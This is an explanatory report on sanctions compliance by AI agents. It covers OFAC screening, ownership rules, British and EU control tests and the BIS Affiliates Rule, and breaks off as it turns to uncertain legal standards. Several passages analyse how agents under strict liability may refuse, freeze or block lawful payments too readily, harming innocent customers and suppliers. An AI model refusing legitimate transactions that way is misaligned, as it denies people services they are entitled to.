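# Can AI agents comply with sanctions law? Strict liability, unclear ownership rules and the cost of refusing too much

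## How sanctions screening works and what the law demands of it

Sanctions screening means checking customers, payments and trading partners against lists of people and organisations that the law forbids doing business with. In the United States, the lists and rules come from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers and enforces economic sanctions against foreign governments, groups, companies and individuals. Banks do most of this work with matching software and human reviewers. Some now give parts of it to AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools, such as searching records, closing alerts or sending payments.

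Suppose a furniture importer in Ohio instructs its payment company to send $48,000 to a trading company in Cyprus. An AI agent at the payment company handles the instruction. The Cypriot company is not on any sanctions list, but a company register shows that most of it belongs to a holding company whose only shareholder has the same first name and surname as a man on OFAC's list. The register gives no date of birth. The agent could send the money, freeze it, return it, ask the importer for ownership papers, or pass the case to a human. Without more facts, it cannot tell whether this is a routine purchase or a payment the law requires it to freeze. Sending the money could violate federal law, and freezing it could wrong an innocent supplier.

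### What the law forbids, and to whom

OFAC's best-known list is the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, or SDN List. It held over 17,000 names in mid-2026, according to *OFAC Screening Requirements*, a guide from Alessa, which sells compliance software. Each entry includes whatever identifiers OFAC has. For example, on 24 April 2026 OFAC listed Costin Shipping Limited, a Hong Kong company, for operating in Iran's petroleum sector. The notice (OFAC, 2026) gave a shipping identification number, a Hong Kong registration number and a founding date of 12 March 2025. A search of the list would therefore not have found the company during its first thirteen months.

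A person on the SDN List is blocked, which means Americans must freeze any property in which that person has an interest and may not deal in it. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, an entity is also blocked if one or more blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. The Cypriot company could therefore be blocked even though it is not on the list.

Friling Law's *OFAC Compliance Legal Framework Enforcement Risks and 2024–2025 Enforcement Developments* explains that these duties bind US citizens, green card holders, US companies and, in many cases, their foreign subsidiaries. Foreigners with no such tie can still face penalties if they cause an American person or firm to break the rules. Some programmes reach further. According to ABA Banking Journal (2024), OFAC clarified that foreign persons who re-export certain US goods, technology or services must comply even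 when no American takes part.

Civil liability under these rules is strict, which means a company or individual can be liable "regardless of knowledge or the degree of fault", as the insurer Standard Club puts it. An honest mistake about who owns a supplier is still a violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OFAC Year-in-Review 2021 Part II* describes cases from that year against a cloud software provider, a virtual currency processor and an online money transmitter. Many of the companies had not known that their customers or end users were in sanctioned places, but this was no defence.

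Criminal liability requires wilfulness, so a firm whose reviewer misreads a company register has committed a civil violation at most. A manager who orders staff to delete a blocked person's name from payment messages risks up to 20 years in prison under the statute behind most sanctions programmes. The 20-year figure comes from Mr. Sanctions' *Burning Question* (2026), which the AI model Claude wrote for a sanctions blog to explain the penalty regulations that OFAC brought into force on 25 September 2026. Those regulations consolidate existing procedure without changing the standards. Mr. Sanctions' *September 24, 2026* (2026) reproduces OFAC's own announcement, which also describes them as a consolidation. In a civil case, OFAC sends a notice, the firm has 30 days to answer, and OFAC may then issue a penalty that only a federal court can review.

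The law does not require firms to screen. It prohibits them from dealing with blocked persons and leaves them to decide how to comply. Alessa calls checking the SDN List a best practice, and OFAC acknowledges in its 2019 compliance framework that its regulations do not require a formal compliance programme. Good screening still lowers the chance of a violation, and it can reduce the penalty if one occurs. A firm that had an effective programme at the time of the violation may pay less, and OFAC may take the programme into account when deciding whether to class the case as egregious.

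### From a name search to a decision

Screening begins with software that looks for possible matches between the name on an account or payment and the names and aliases on the lists. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, explains that high transaction volumes push firms to automate this step. Searching only for identical names would miss typing errors and alternative Latin spellings of Arabic or Russian names, so most systems use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings are. One common measure, edit distance, counts the letters that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn one string into the other. OFAC offers a public search tool that compares both characters and sounds and gives an exact match a score of 100. OFAC explains that users set the lowest score that counts as a possible match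 with a slider. A lower threshold finds more disguised names but also flags more unrelated people.

Every pair above the threshold becomes an alert, which goes to a level-1 reviewer. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts* (Huyut, 2026), a study by a researcher at a Turkish bank, describes this job in detail. The reviewer follows a written policy and may clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer is someone else. Under the study's policy, that evidence must be either a date of birth that conflicts with every date on the list entry or a different name, not just a variant spelling, a change of word order or a name with a part left out. A different nationality is not enough. The reviewer escalates all other alerts to a level-2 investigator and has no power to block anything.

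OFAC does not prescribe the two levels, but the guidance on judging alerts that it rewrote in September 2026 describes similar steps. The firm first finds out which list the alert concerns, since screening software often mixes OFAC's lists with those of other agencies and the vendor's own. It then checks whether the match is to a listed name. If the alert instead points to a sanctioned country, or to an unlisted company that may be blocked because of who owns it, OFAC suggests escalating to a supervisor or the compliance department before acting. For a listed name, the reviewer compares every detail in the entry with everything the firm knows. A shared address is weak evidence of a match, because many businesses can register at the same one.

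Whoever takes over an escalated case collects the information the reviewer lacked, such as a birth certificate, a driving licence or a company's registration papers. If the match holds, the firm checks whether an OFAC licence or an exemption covers the transaction, and blocks or rejects it if neither does. The firm may also proceed once it can, in OFAC's words, "reasonably determine the match is not valid". In its guidance, OFAC does not promise immunity to a firm whose reasonable determination turns out to be wrong. The firm should record what it checked and the reasons for its decision, and OFAC can demand to see that record.

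Some firms keep what OFAC calls a "false hit list" of people they have reviewed and cleared, and their software suppresses later alerts on those people. This spares customers whose names resemble a sanctioned person's from being investigated again at every payment. But if someone was cleared by mistake, the error may be repeated without another review.

Escalation of a possible match now ends inside the firm. In the previous version of its guidance, OFAC told firms with a close match to call its hotline. *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) recommended that firms talk to OFAC before blocking unless they had an exact match or otherwise knew that the party was a target. Since September 2026, OFAC has stated that it does not confirm matches or false positives and wants firms to make their own risk-based decisions. Firms can still call the hotline with questions about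 the guidance. An AI agent can escalate to a better-informed human, but that human cannot get the government to confirm whether the customer is a sanctions target.

### Blocking, rejecting and asking

Sanctions law distinguishes between different ways a bank can refuse a payment, and what happens to the money depends on which one applies.

When a firm blocks a payment, it freezes the funds in a separate, interest-bearing account at a federally insured institution in the United States, and nobody may withdraw them without OFAC's authority. The firm must report the blocking to OFAC within 10 business days, and again each year for as long as it holds the property. If the rules prohibit a payment but no blocked person has an interest in it, the firm instead rejects it, which means declining the transaction and letting the sender keep the money. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example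 of a transfer to a non-blocked person in Iran. The firm must also report a rejection within 10 business days.

If a customer asks a bank whether they can send money to Cuba, the bank may answer, and it has nothing to freeze or report. But according to OFAC, a firm that receives an instruction to pay a blocked person must stop the payment. If a listed person applies for an account and encloses a deposit, the bank must both decline the application and freeze the deposit.

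This matters for software that refuses payments when in doubt. If a blocked person owns the Cypriot company, sending the importer's $48,000 back would be a violation, even though it looks cautious, because the payment company had a duty to freeze the money. If the owner merely shares a name with a listed man, the payment company should make the payment. If no blocked person is involved but the furniture comes from Iran, the company may have to reject the payment and report it.

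Freezing property when in doubt is no safer for the people concerned. A firm that later releases the property must report the release as well, and it cannot always release the property on its own authority. When OFAC (2024) revised its reporting rules, one commenter questioned whether the agency could require a bank to seek permission to release an American's money that the bank had frozen because of a false name match.

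A firm can ask for more information without committing to any of these outcomes, and OFAC expects this in its guidance when the firm has few details. Asking takes time, and the answer comes from a party with an interest in the payment going through. In the Cypriot case, a date of birth for the holding company's shareholder might be enough to clear or confirm the match.

### Two kinds of error

Screening can miss a blocked person, or it can produce a false positive by flagging or refusing someone who is not blocked. Allen and Hatfield list the usual consequences as penalties and a weaker national defence for misses, and compliance work, slow payments and annoyed customers for false positives. For some people, the harm from a false positive goes well beyond annoyance. A false refusal is also much more serious than a false alert that a reviewer closes in two minutes, although both count as false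 positives.

Even a good screen produces mostly false alerts, because blocked persons are rare among customers. If a bank has 100,000 customers, 20 of them blocked, and its software flags 95 percent of the blocked customers and 2 percent of the others, it will produce 19 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Not blocked | 2,000 | 97,980 | 99,980 |
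| Total | 2,019 | 97,981 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,019 alerts, 19 are genuine, or just under 1 percent. If the bank bought software with the same detection rate and a tenth of the false alerts, it would get 200 false alerts and 19 real ones, so more than nine in ten would still be false. A reviewer who closed all 2,019 original alerts unread would be right 99 percent of the time but would miss every blocked customer the software had found. Overall accuracy is therefore a nearly worthless measure of a reviewer, human or machine. Evaluating a reviewer requires both the share of blocked persons missed and the number of innocent people flagged.

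Huyut measured both by checking 12,200 synthetic customers against the UK and EU lists. A fuzzy name search raised an alert on 93 percent of the listed persons and on 1,653 innocent customers. Roughly four in ten flagged customers were therefore genuine cases, a far higher share than in the invented bank. The share was higher mostly because Huyut made about one customer in ten a listed person, in order to have enough of them to study. Many of the innocent customers were deliberate namesakes or near-namesakes, which added false alerts and lowered the share. The rates are useful for comparing the methods, but they are a poor guide to how many alerts a real bank would see.

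The one blocked customer in the table's "no alert" column is the hardest to catch, because no reviewer ever learns of the case. Companies blocked only through their owners tend to end up in that column. The Cypriot company's name isn't on the list, so searching for it won't produce a match, however well the matching works. An alert can arise only if somebody has also traced the owners and screened their names.

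### The agent as reviewer and as payer

An AI agent may review the alerts that screening software raises. The software has already found a possible match, a policy defines what counts as evidence, and the agent clears the alert or escalates it. Huyut gave this level-1 job to three language models that a bank could run on its own machines, and they failed to escalate between 1.5 and 2.2 percent of the listed persons whose alerts they reviewed. Allen and Hatfield propose a narrower role, in which a language model handles only the comparisons that exact and fuzzy matching leave uncertain.

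An agent may also make payments itself. The agent in the example could work for the importer instead of the payment company, with authority to choose suppliers and settle invoices. It may never receive an alert, so it has to notice for itself that ownership is in question, find the records, and judge when it has searched enough, all while trying to complete a purchase that its user wants. The importer is a US person, just as its bank is. Because civil liability does not depend on what anyone knew, the importer has no defence in saying that a model sent the money rather than a clerk.

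Both kinds of agent must decide when to clear, block, reject, ask or escalate. The firm behind the agent is liable for any violation the agent misses, no matter how careful the firm was. Ownership information is often unavailable, and the rules don't settle some cases. But most of the people an over-cautious agent would stop have done nothing wrong.

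## What the legal texts say about ownership, and what they leave open

OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) sets out the current version of the 50 Percent Rule, which counts both direct and indirect ownership. Adding several blocked owners' stakes together was new, as Cleary Gottlieb explained in *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* (2014). If two blocked partners each own 30 percent of a company, their stakes now count as 60 percent and the company is blocked, which it would not have been before the 2014 guidance.

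Software can apply this part of the law without judgment if it has complete shareholding data. The parts on control, trusts, proxies and sales made around the time of a listing require someone to weigh facts, and OFAC has given no formula for doing so.

### Ownership as a calculation

The guidance does not define "indirectly", but OFAC does so in question 401 of its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A blocked person owns shares indirectly if the shares belong to another entity and blocked persons own 50 percent or more of that entity. This yields a short procedure:

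1. Mark everyone on the SDN List as blocked.
2. For each unmarked entity, add up the percentages that marked owners hold directly.
3. If the total is 50 or more, mark the entity as blocked.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass marks nothing new.

Let B be the set of marked persons and entities, and let w(b, e) be the share of entity e that b holds directly. The procedure adds entity e to B when the sum of w(b, e) over every b in B is at least 0.5. It never removes a mark and the number of entities is finite, so it always stops. The order in which it checks them does not affect the result.

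In OFAC's first worked example, blocked person X owns 50 percent of Entity A, which owns 50 percent of Entity B. The first pass marks A and the second marks B, so both are blocked. A programmer might instead multiply the shares down the chain, find that X's stake in B is 25 percent, and wrongly clear B. The table shows the results of both methods for OFAC's example and three other structures.

| Structure | Share held directly by blocked owners | Result under the rule | X's share by multiplication |
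|---|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A; A owns 50% of B | 50% of B | B is blocked | 25% |
| X owns 50% of A and 10% of B; A owns 40% of B | 50% of B | B is blocked | 30% |
| X owns 25% of A and 25% of B; A and B each own 50% of C | 0% of C | C is not blocked | 25% |
| X owns 40% of A and 40% of C; A owns 60% of C | 40% of C | C is not blocked | 64% |

Multiplying ownership percentages gives X's economic stake in a company. Under the 50 Percent Rule, however, once A is blocked, everything A owns counts in full, no matter how little of A's value belongs to X. In a chain of ten companies where X owns half of the first and each company owns half of the next, X's economic stake in the last company is about 0.1 percent, yet that company is blocked. Software that multiplied would miss it. Such software can also block too much. In the last row of the table, it would freeze C's property because X has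 a 64 percent economic stake in C, but the rule does not block C, since A is not blocked and A's shares in C do not count.

OFAC's definition can leave open whether companies that own each other are blocked. Suppose X, a blocked person, owns 40 percent of A and 40 percent of B, A owns the other 60 percent of B, and B owns the other 60 percent of A. X is the only outside owner of either company. The procedure marks neither company as blocked, because the only marked owner of each is X, with 40 percent. But if we assume that both companies are blocked, both meet OFAC's definition, since blocked persons then own all of each. The definition is consistent with both answers, so an agent that finds such a loop should escalate it.

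OFAC's guidance refers to a "50 percent or greater interest" without specifying whether that means share capital, votes or rights to profit, which can differ in a company with several classes of shares. Some sanctions programmes also block certain entities because of who controls them, and OFAC gave Cuba and Sudan as examples in 2014. Software therefore needs data on which programme each listed person falls under, as well as ownership records, which are often incomplete or missing.

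The 50 Percent Rule is easy to apply to the Cypriot trading company once the identity of the holding company's only shareholder is known, but the rule cannot establish that identity. If he is the listed man, the holding company is blocked, and so is the trading company, because the holding company owns most of it. If he is someone else with the same name, neither company is blocked on the facts in the register.

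### Control, signatures and sales

OFAC has long held that its 50 percent rule "speaks only to ownership and not to control", a position quoted in *50 Percent is Not Enough*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. A company whose blocked chief executive owns 10 percent of it is therefore not blocked under the rule. But OFAC's 2014 guidance advised caution with such companies, because OFAC might later list them or take enforcement action.

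Some dealings with a company that is not blocked are still prohibited. OFAC explains in Question 400 of its *Frequently Asked Questions* that Americans generally may not enter into a contract that a blocked executive signs on behalf of such a company, because the transaction involves a blocked person. Even after an agent has correctly worked out that a supplier is not blocked, it must therefore check who is negotiating and signing for the supplier. This is a simple name search if the agent has the contract, but a payment agent may see only the company's name, account number and invoice.

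Blocking also covers more than whole companies, because OFAC defines an interest in property to include present, future and contingent interests "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". A trust fund, a jet or a bank account can be blocked property even if no blocked person appears as its owner. The ownership calculation can therefore show that an entity is blocked, but it cannot rule out that a blocked person has some other interest in the money passing through the entity's account.

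A blocked person can try to escape the rule by selling shares until they own less than half of the company. If the shares are in the United States or an American holds them, OFAC does not recognise a transfer it has not authorised. According to OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), the shares stay blocked until OFAC authorises dealings in them or takes the seller off the list. An agent therefore needs to know when the shares were transferred and where they were at the time, as well as who owns them now. For shares held abroad, it must then consider whether the seller really gave them up.

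### The 2026 advisory on sham transactions

This guidance, an OFAC advisory issued on 31 March 2026, defines a sham transaction as one that hides a blocked person's continuing interest in property instead of ending it. In one example, a blocked oligarch transferred a private jet to a trust whose only beneficiary was his unsanctioned wife, but he kept travelling on the jet. In another, a company sanctioned for drug trafficking reincorporated under a new name with new nominal owners and continued the same business.

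The case of Vladimir Potanin, a Russian businessman whom the United States sanctioned in December 2022, shows where the ownership calculation fails. Potanin transferred Sentimare Enterprises, a Cypriot company he ultimately owned, to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each with one of his four minor children as its only beneficiary. An agent that ran the calculation before June 2024, when the United States listed Sentimare and the foundations, would have found nothing blocked, because none of the children or foundations was on the list. But OFAC reports that before the listing it had already concluded that Potanin kept an interest in the foundations, and had stopped their funds from moving through American banks.

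OFAC lists seven red flags for such arrangements. Software could collect at least some of the facts behind each one, but those facts do not settle the matter.

- **Commercially unreasonable terms.** The price of a transfer may be on record. Whether unrelated parties would have agreed to it depends on what the property was worth.
- **Transfer to relatives or close associates.** Records can show a family tie or shared directorships, but seldom whether the new owner acts independently.
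- **Unclear purpose.** OFAC is suspicious of transfers with no apparent business reason, and of new owners with little experience of the kind of property they have received.
- **Unduly complex structures.** An agent can count layers of companies and note where they are registered. It must then judge whether the complexity has a legitimate purpose.
- **Continued involvement.** A blocked person may still use, manage or dispose of the property, perhaps through a proxy.
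- **Timing.** An agent can calculate the days between a transfer and a listing, but OFAC gives no number of days that counts as close.
- **Evasive answers.** Vague replies about a blocked person's role can be evidence of concealment, and so can a failure to reply.

The last red flag affects an agent that asks for documents when it is in doubt. The supplier's reply, or failure to reply, becomes evidence. If the agent asks who controls the holding company, gets no answer and pays anyway, the firm's records will contain a red flag that the firm ignored.

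No red flag, alone or combined with others, is "determinative", and the list is not exhaustive. OFAC wants firms to consider all the circumstances and has set no number of flags at which property becomes blocked, so an agent can't rely on counting them. If a father transfers property to his daughter shortly before he is listed, that raises two flags but might still be an ordinary inheritance plan. Proof that he still decides what happens to the property is much stronger evidence, though it raises only one flag.

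OFAC limits when firms need to check for these flags. It recommends a review when they come across information that a blocked person previously held an interest in the property, and it describes the flags as suited to cases with a "prior, documented interest". A firm therefore need not treat every family trust as suspect. In the Cypriot case, an agent would have reason to check the flags if older filings showed that a listed man had transferred the holding company to his brother. The agent would need historical filings as well as the current register to find this out.

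OFAC describes the advisory as "explanatory only" and says it changes no legal obligation, so ignoring it is not in itself a violation. The regulations it explains are binding, however, and liability under them is strict. OFAC adds that it does not seek to disturb good-faith dealings in property "in which no blocked interest exists". That statement covers only dealings that do not breach the blocking rules anyway, so it does not protect a firm that investigates in good faith and wrongly concludes that a blocked person has sold their interest.

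### Whether the advisory changes the rule

Davis Polk, a law firm, argues that the advisory weakens a clear rule that businesses had relied on for years. It says OFAC chose an ownership test to give the public a rule that was easy to apply, even though the rule would miss some entities that blocked persons control. OFAC had already warned about sham sales in question 402 of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, but Davis Polk understood that warning to cover blocked persons who secretly kept their ownership. The advisory refers to "interests" of any kind. If the power to direct an entity's assets, or to benefit from them, is such an interest, a blocked person's control can make property blocked. Davis Polk sees no clear limit that would keep this exception from overriding the ownership test.

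Davis Polk also points out that many of the red flags have innocent explanations. Wealthy people put assets in trust for their children, companies have commercial and legal reasons for complex structures, and genuine sales often happen around the time of a sanctions listing. A blocked shareholder is a serious problem for a company, so the other owners have good reason to want a quick sale. The firm complains that OFAC gives no guidance on how to conclude that property is not blocked once a red flag has appeared. This is slightly overstated, since OFAC accepts that a sale between unrelated parties at fair market value in a competitive market would tend to show a genuine transfer. It gives no comparable guidance for a trust or a gift within a family, where there is no market price.

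Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* presents the advisory as a continuation of existing practice. It says the rule still stands but is "a floor, not a ceiling", and that OFAC has only written down what its recent enforcement actions had already made clear. WilmerHale takes a middle position, finding that OFAC is "not necessarily abandoning" the 50 Percent Rule but that the advisory has to be reconciled with it. WilmerHale suggests OFAC could do this by arguing that a blocked person can have a property interest without owning any equity. The advisory may also help OFAC show in future cases that it gave firms fair notice of this reading.

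The 2014 guidance supports both readings. Its very broad definition of an interest favours OFAC, but it also uses the phrase "non-blocked entity" for a company that a blocked person may control without a majority stake, which suggests that control alone does not make a company blocked. Both readings can hold if control matters mainly as evidence that a blocked person has kept an interest in particular property. A company would then not be blocked just because its manager was a blocked person with no stake in it, but it might be if a blocked founder had given it to a nephew and still directed it. OFAC has not stated this limit, and Davis Polk thinks the advisory could be read as covering entities in which the blocked person never held half.

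GVA Capital, IPI Partners and the fiduciary of a family trust relied on the narrower reading after obtaining legal advice that the investment or trust was not blocked, and OFAC still took action against each of them in 2025. An agent that clears every entity below 50 percent would follow the rule as lawyers long understood it but still expose its firm to penalties. An agent that escalates every trust, family transfer and complex structure would stop many people with no connection to sanctions. Escalating cases that meet OFAC's condition of a documented earlier interest would be more selective.

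### Control in British and European law

British sanctions apply to entities that a listed person owns or controls, so a company they control can face an asset freeze even if its owners are not listed. HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) reproduces the test from the Russia regulations. The first condition is fairly mechanical and is met if the listed person holds, directly or indirectly, more than half of the shares, more than half of the votes, or the right to appoint or remove most of the board. The second is met if the listed person could reasonably be expected to get the company's affairs run as they wish if they chose to, by whatever means and at least "in significant respects".

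The European Union also tests for both ownership and control. The Council of the EU's guidance lists signs of control, such as the power to appoint or remove most of the board and the right to use a company's assets. A firm can still show that the listed person does not have control in a particular case. The EU and the United States both set the ownership threshold at "50% or more" and add stakes together, according to the *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026) from the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the part of the British Treasury that enforces financial sanctions.

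| | Ownership threshold | Stakes of several listed owners | General control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (OFAC) | 50% or more | Added together | No |
| United Kingdom | More than 50% | Generally not added together | Yes |
| European Union | 50% or more | Added together | Yes |

In June 2026, OFAC and OFSI published a joint comparison of their systems, *The U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (HM Treasury, 2026). The law firm Steptoe's commentary, *OFAC and OFSI Publish First Joint Sanctions Compliance Guide*, emphasises the differences in threshold, aggregation and control. For example, a joint venture in which a listed person holds exactly half the shares is blocked under the American rule. It does not meet the British ownership test, though it may still meet the control test. If a listed person owns 20 percent of a company and can replace most of its directors, the company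 meets the British control test but falls short of OFAC's ownership threshold. A payment agent that works for a bank in both countries must run separate tests and can correctly get different answers about the same company.

The British control test depends on what someone could do, whether or not they have done it. HM Treasury illustrates this with a founder who, after being listed, transfers all his shares to three associates and resigns as a director. There is no sign that he still runs the company, but an earlier agreement lets him replace most of the board at any time by written notice, which is good reason to believe he could take control if he chose. The example is easier than most real cases because this right also appears to meet the mechanical first condition. A founder with no written rights, whose former employees now run the company, would be a better test of the second condition.

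The English courts have disagreed about how far the second condition reaches. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), the defendants argued in the Court of Appeal that listed officials, including President Putin, controlled a bank owned almost entirely by Russia's central bank. The court did not need to decide the point, but it thought the wording did not exclude control through political office. It accepted that, on this reading, Putin might control every company in Russia, and considered any remedy a matter for ministers and Parliament.

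A few weeks later, in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*, the High Court had to decide whether Putin controlled a trading company in the Lukoil group. The judge read the condition as covering influence that a listed person already has over a company, not influence he could gain by using state power, so Putin's ability to take over Lukoil if he wanted to was not enough. That November, the British government stated in guidance that it does not presume a listed official controls a private company merely because the company is based in that official's country.

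In *Hellard v Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024), Deputy Judge Nicholas Thompsell divided control into four categories. In the first, a person has a legal right to control a company now. In the second, he is "calling the shots" without one. In the third, he has the legal means to obtain control later. In the fourth, no one can show that he is in control now, but there is good reason to believe that he could be if he wished. HM Treasury includes these categories in its document but appears to have swapped the labels of the last two. It calls the category that depends on legal means "de facto" and the other "de jure", so an agent that relied on the document could misclassify both.

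All these judgments interpret the same sentence. To determine whether a privately owned Russian supplier is subject to the freeze, an agent would need the case law, the government's guidance and evidence about the particular company, as well as the sentence itself.

Firms must assess control, and liability for a breach is strict in Britain too. HM Treasury suspects that this has led some firms to drop legitimate customers. *Ownership and control*, OFSI's summary of the 42 responses to the government's call for evidence on these difficulties, reports that potential control comes up most often under the Russia sanctions and in cases with state-linked entities, politically connected people and trusts. Firms told OFSI that having to decide on limited information raises their costs, because they pay for outside lawyers and delay decisions for senior review. They found legal concepts helpful for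 understanding control, but "not always reliable" for applying the test.

The British rules may change. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) wrote in August that the government was still considering a threshold of "50% or more" and the aggregation of stakes. Both changes would bring the British ownership test closer to OFAC's. On the control test, Crowell & Moring's *UK Government Seeks Evidence on Ownership and Control in Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) describes the call for evidence as fact-finding, not a proposal for imminent reform.

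### The Affiliates Rule and unknown percentages

OFAC leaves each firm to judge what to do when it knows an owner's name but not the size of the stake. The US Commerce Department has written an instruction for this situation in the Affiliates Rule, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in the Federal Register (2025) and put into effect on 29 September 2025. BIS controls exports, and exporters need a licence to supply certain goods and technology to the foreign parties on its Entity List.

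Until then, a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company was not restricted unless BIS listed it too. BIS was concerned that listed companies could set up new companies to get around the controls, so it adopted OFAC's threshold and extended the restrictions to any foreign entity in which listed parties together own 50 percent or more. The rule also covers affiliates of companies on a separate list of military end users and of certain persons on the SDN List. In one of BIS's examples, two listed companies own 35 and 15 percent of Company C, which owns half of Company D. Both C and D fall under the restrictions, and the stricter of the two owners' licence requirements applies. The algorithm for OFAC's rule identifies the same companies, but for BIS's rule it must also track each owner's licence requirements down the chain.

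Exporters are strictly liable under the Affiliates Rule, and BIS says they have "an affirmative duty to determine the ownership" of the other parties. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot determine the percentage, BIS calls this Red Flag 29. Before shipping, the exporter must resolve the uncertainty, obtain a licence or find a licence exception that applies. An exporter that applies for a licence must name the listed owner, describe its research and explain why it could not find the percentage. If BIS establishes that listed parties own less than half of the customer, it returns the application with a note that no licence is needed.

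A programmer could turn Red Flag 29 into a third outcome alongside "restricted" and "not restricted". An agent that found a listed shareholder but not the size of its stake would hold the shipment and pass the case to whoever applies for licences. OFAC urges appropriate due diligence in such a case but has no equivalent red flag.

The instruction does not cover every gap in the records. As BIS words it, Red Flag 29 applies when a listed party is known to own part of an entity. If a company register names no owners, the exporter still has a duty to find out who they are and is still liable for a mistake, but the red flag does not specify when the exporter can stop searching. BIS also asks for extra checks when a listed party has a significant minority stake in the customer, shares board members with it or shows other signs of control. Like OFAC, BIS does not say how much checking is enough.

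BIS acknowledged that complying with the rule would take more work than searching a list, especially when the listed owner is a private company. The government's Consolidated Screening List would no longer include everyone subject to Entity List restrictions. BIS still expected the Entity List changes to produce only 170 extra licence applications a year. That figure excludes sales that exporters would abandon because they could not establish who owned the customer.

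The rule had been in force for six weeks when BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 through a second notice in the Federal Register (2025). According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, China agreed in exchange to suspend export controls on rare earths and related measures it had announced that October. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends it to 10 January 2027.

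DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China also extended the suspension of its own controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months from 10 November.

Unless BIS acts again, the Affiliates Rule will return in January 2027. BIS extended the suspension without considering the public comments on the rule, which it has kept for future rulemaking, so the terms could still change. An agent that checks exports therefore needs to know when the rule applies as well as its terms. In October 2025, a shipment to an unlisted subsidiary could require a licence because of who owned the subsidiary. In October 2026, it would not have required one for that reason, but from January 2027 it may again.

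## What theory predicts under strict liability and vague rules

A firm can follow the ownership rules as its lawyers understand them and still be liable, and OFAC seldom says in its guidance when a firm may stop checking. Economists and legal scholars have modelled how profit-seeking firms respond to both problems. Their papers deal with car accidents, railway fires and music piracy, so their predictions apply to sanctions only where their assumptions also hold there.

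### Strict liability and the volume of business

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) compared two rules for making people pay for accidents. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less than due care. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident they cause. Both rules encourage people to be careful, but strict liability also gives them a reason to do less of a risky activity. Careful drivers owe nothing under negligence, so they will take trips they barely value even though every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Strictly liable drivers skip trips that are worth less to them than the expected cost of accidents.

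In Shavell's model, a person chooses a level of care x and an amount of activity y, and each unit of activity has an expected accident loss of l(x). If the activity is worth a(x, y) to them, the net benefit to society is a(x, y) − y·l(x). A strictly liable person pays y·l(x), so their private gain equals the net benefit to society, and they choose the best level of both care and activity. Under negligence, a careful person doesn't pay for accidents, so they maximise a(x, y) alone and do too much of the activity. The result also holds for companies, because strict liability raises their prices to cover the accidents they expect to pay for, and customers buy less.

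For a payment company, care is the quality of its screening, and activity is the number of customers and payments it accepts. Under a negligence rule, a company with good screening could take on any number of obscure trading companies without being penalized for the few blocked owners it missed. Under strict liability, each such customer adds to the company's expected penalties, so it will charge them more or turn some away. In Shavell's analysis, some retreat from risky business is a benefit of strict liability, because courts would struggle to set the right level of activity themselves, such as how many miles a person ought to drive.

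Sanctions meet only some of the conditions for this result. Shavell assumes that accidents depend on the injurer's behaviour alone, which roughly fits sanctions because the public can't protect itself from a payment it doesn't know about. He also assumes that the injurer pays an amount equal to the harm done. Sanctions penalties are not based on a measurement of harm, and nobody can say how much one $48,000 payment to a blocked company harms American foreign policy. Finally, he assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run and that everyone is risk neutral, caring only about average outcomes.

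The most doubtful assumption, made in the version of the model with companies, is that a company takes its customers' benefits into account because they can pay for them. A man who shares a name with a listed person might be willing to pay extra for a careful review of his account, but banks do not normally sell one. If the bank closes his account instead, it does not bear his loss.

### Who pays when a firm refuses

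Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, examined this gap for internet providers. Courts and scholars had proposed making providers strictly liable for their users' copyright infringement, using the reasoning Shavell had applied to drivers. Hamdani objected that a provider does not receive the full value of what its users do. In April 2000, Metallica sued Yale University because students were using the music-sharing service Napster on its network, and Yale promptly blocked Napster. The university faced the whole legal risk, while the loss from blocking fell largely on students, including any who had lawful uses for the service.

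Hamdani concludes that strictly liable intermediaries will monitor and block too much, and that how much depends on their business. An auction site that takes a percentage of each sale loses money whenever it removes a lawful listing, so its interests are close to its sellers' interests. A university that provides free internet access loses almost nothing by blocking lawful material. A payment company that earns a small fee on the importer's $48,000 also loses little by refusing the payment. The importer loses more, because it doesn't get the furniture if its own purchasing agent refuses to pay. If Hamdani is right, agents that review alerts for banks will over-refuse more than agents that buy things for their users. Purchasing agents may still refuse too often, because even the importer does not bear the supplier's loss.

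In principle, customers and firms could solve this problem by bargaining. Hamdani argues that transaction costs prevent them and proposes three remedies: strict liability with smaller penalties, regulation of the contract between firm and user, and liability only for inadequate monitoring. OFAC reduces penalties for firms with effective compliance programmes, which is a small step towards the third.

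### When the legal line is uncertain

Shavell's drivers know when they will have to pay. Calfee and Craswell asked what happens when firms do not know where the legal limit is until after they have acted, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985). They followed it with a journal article on the problem, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

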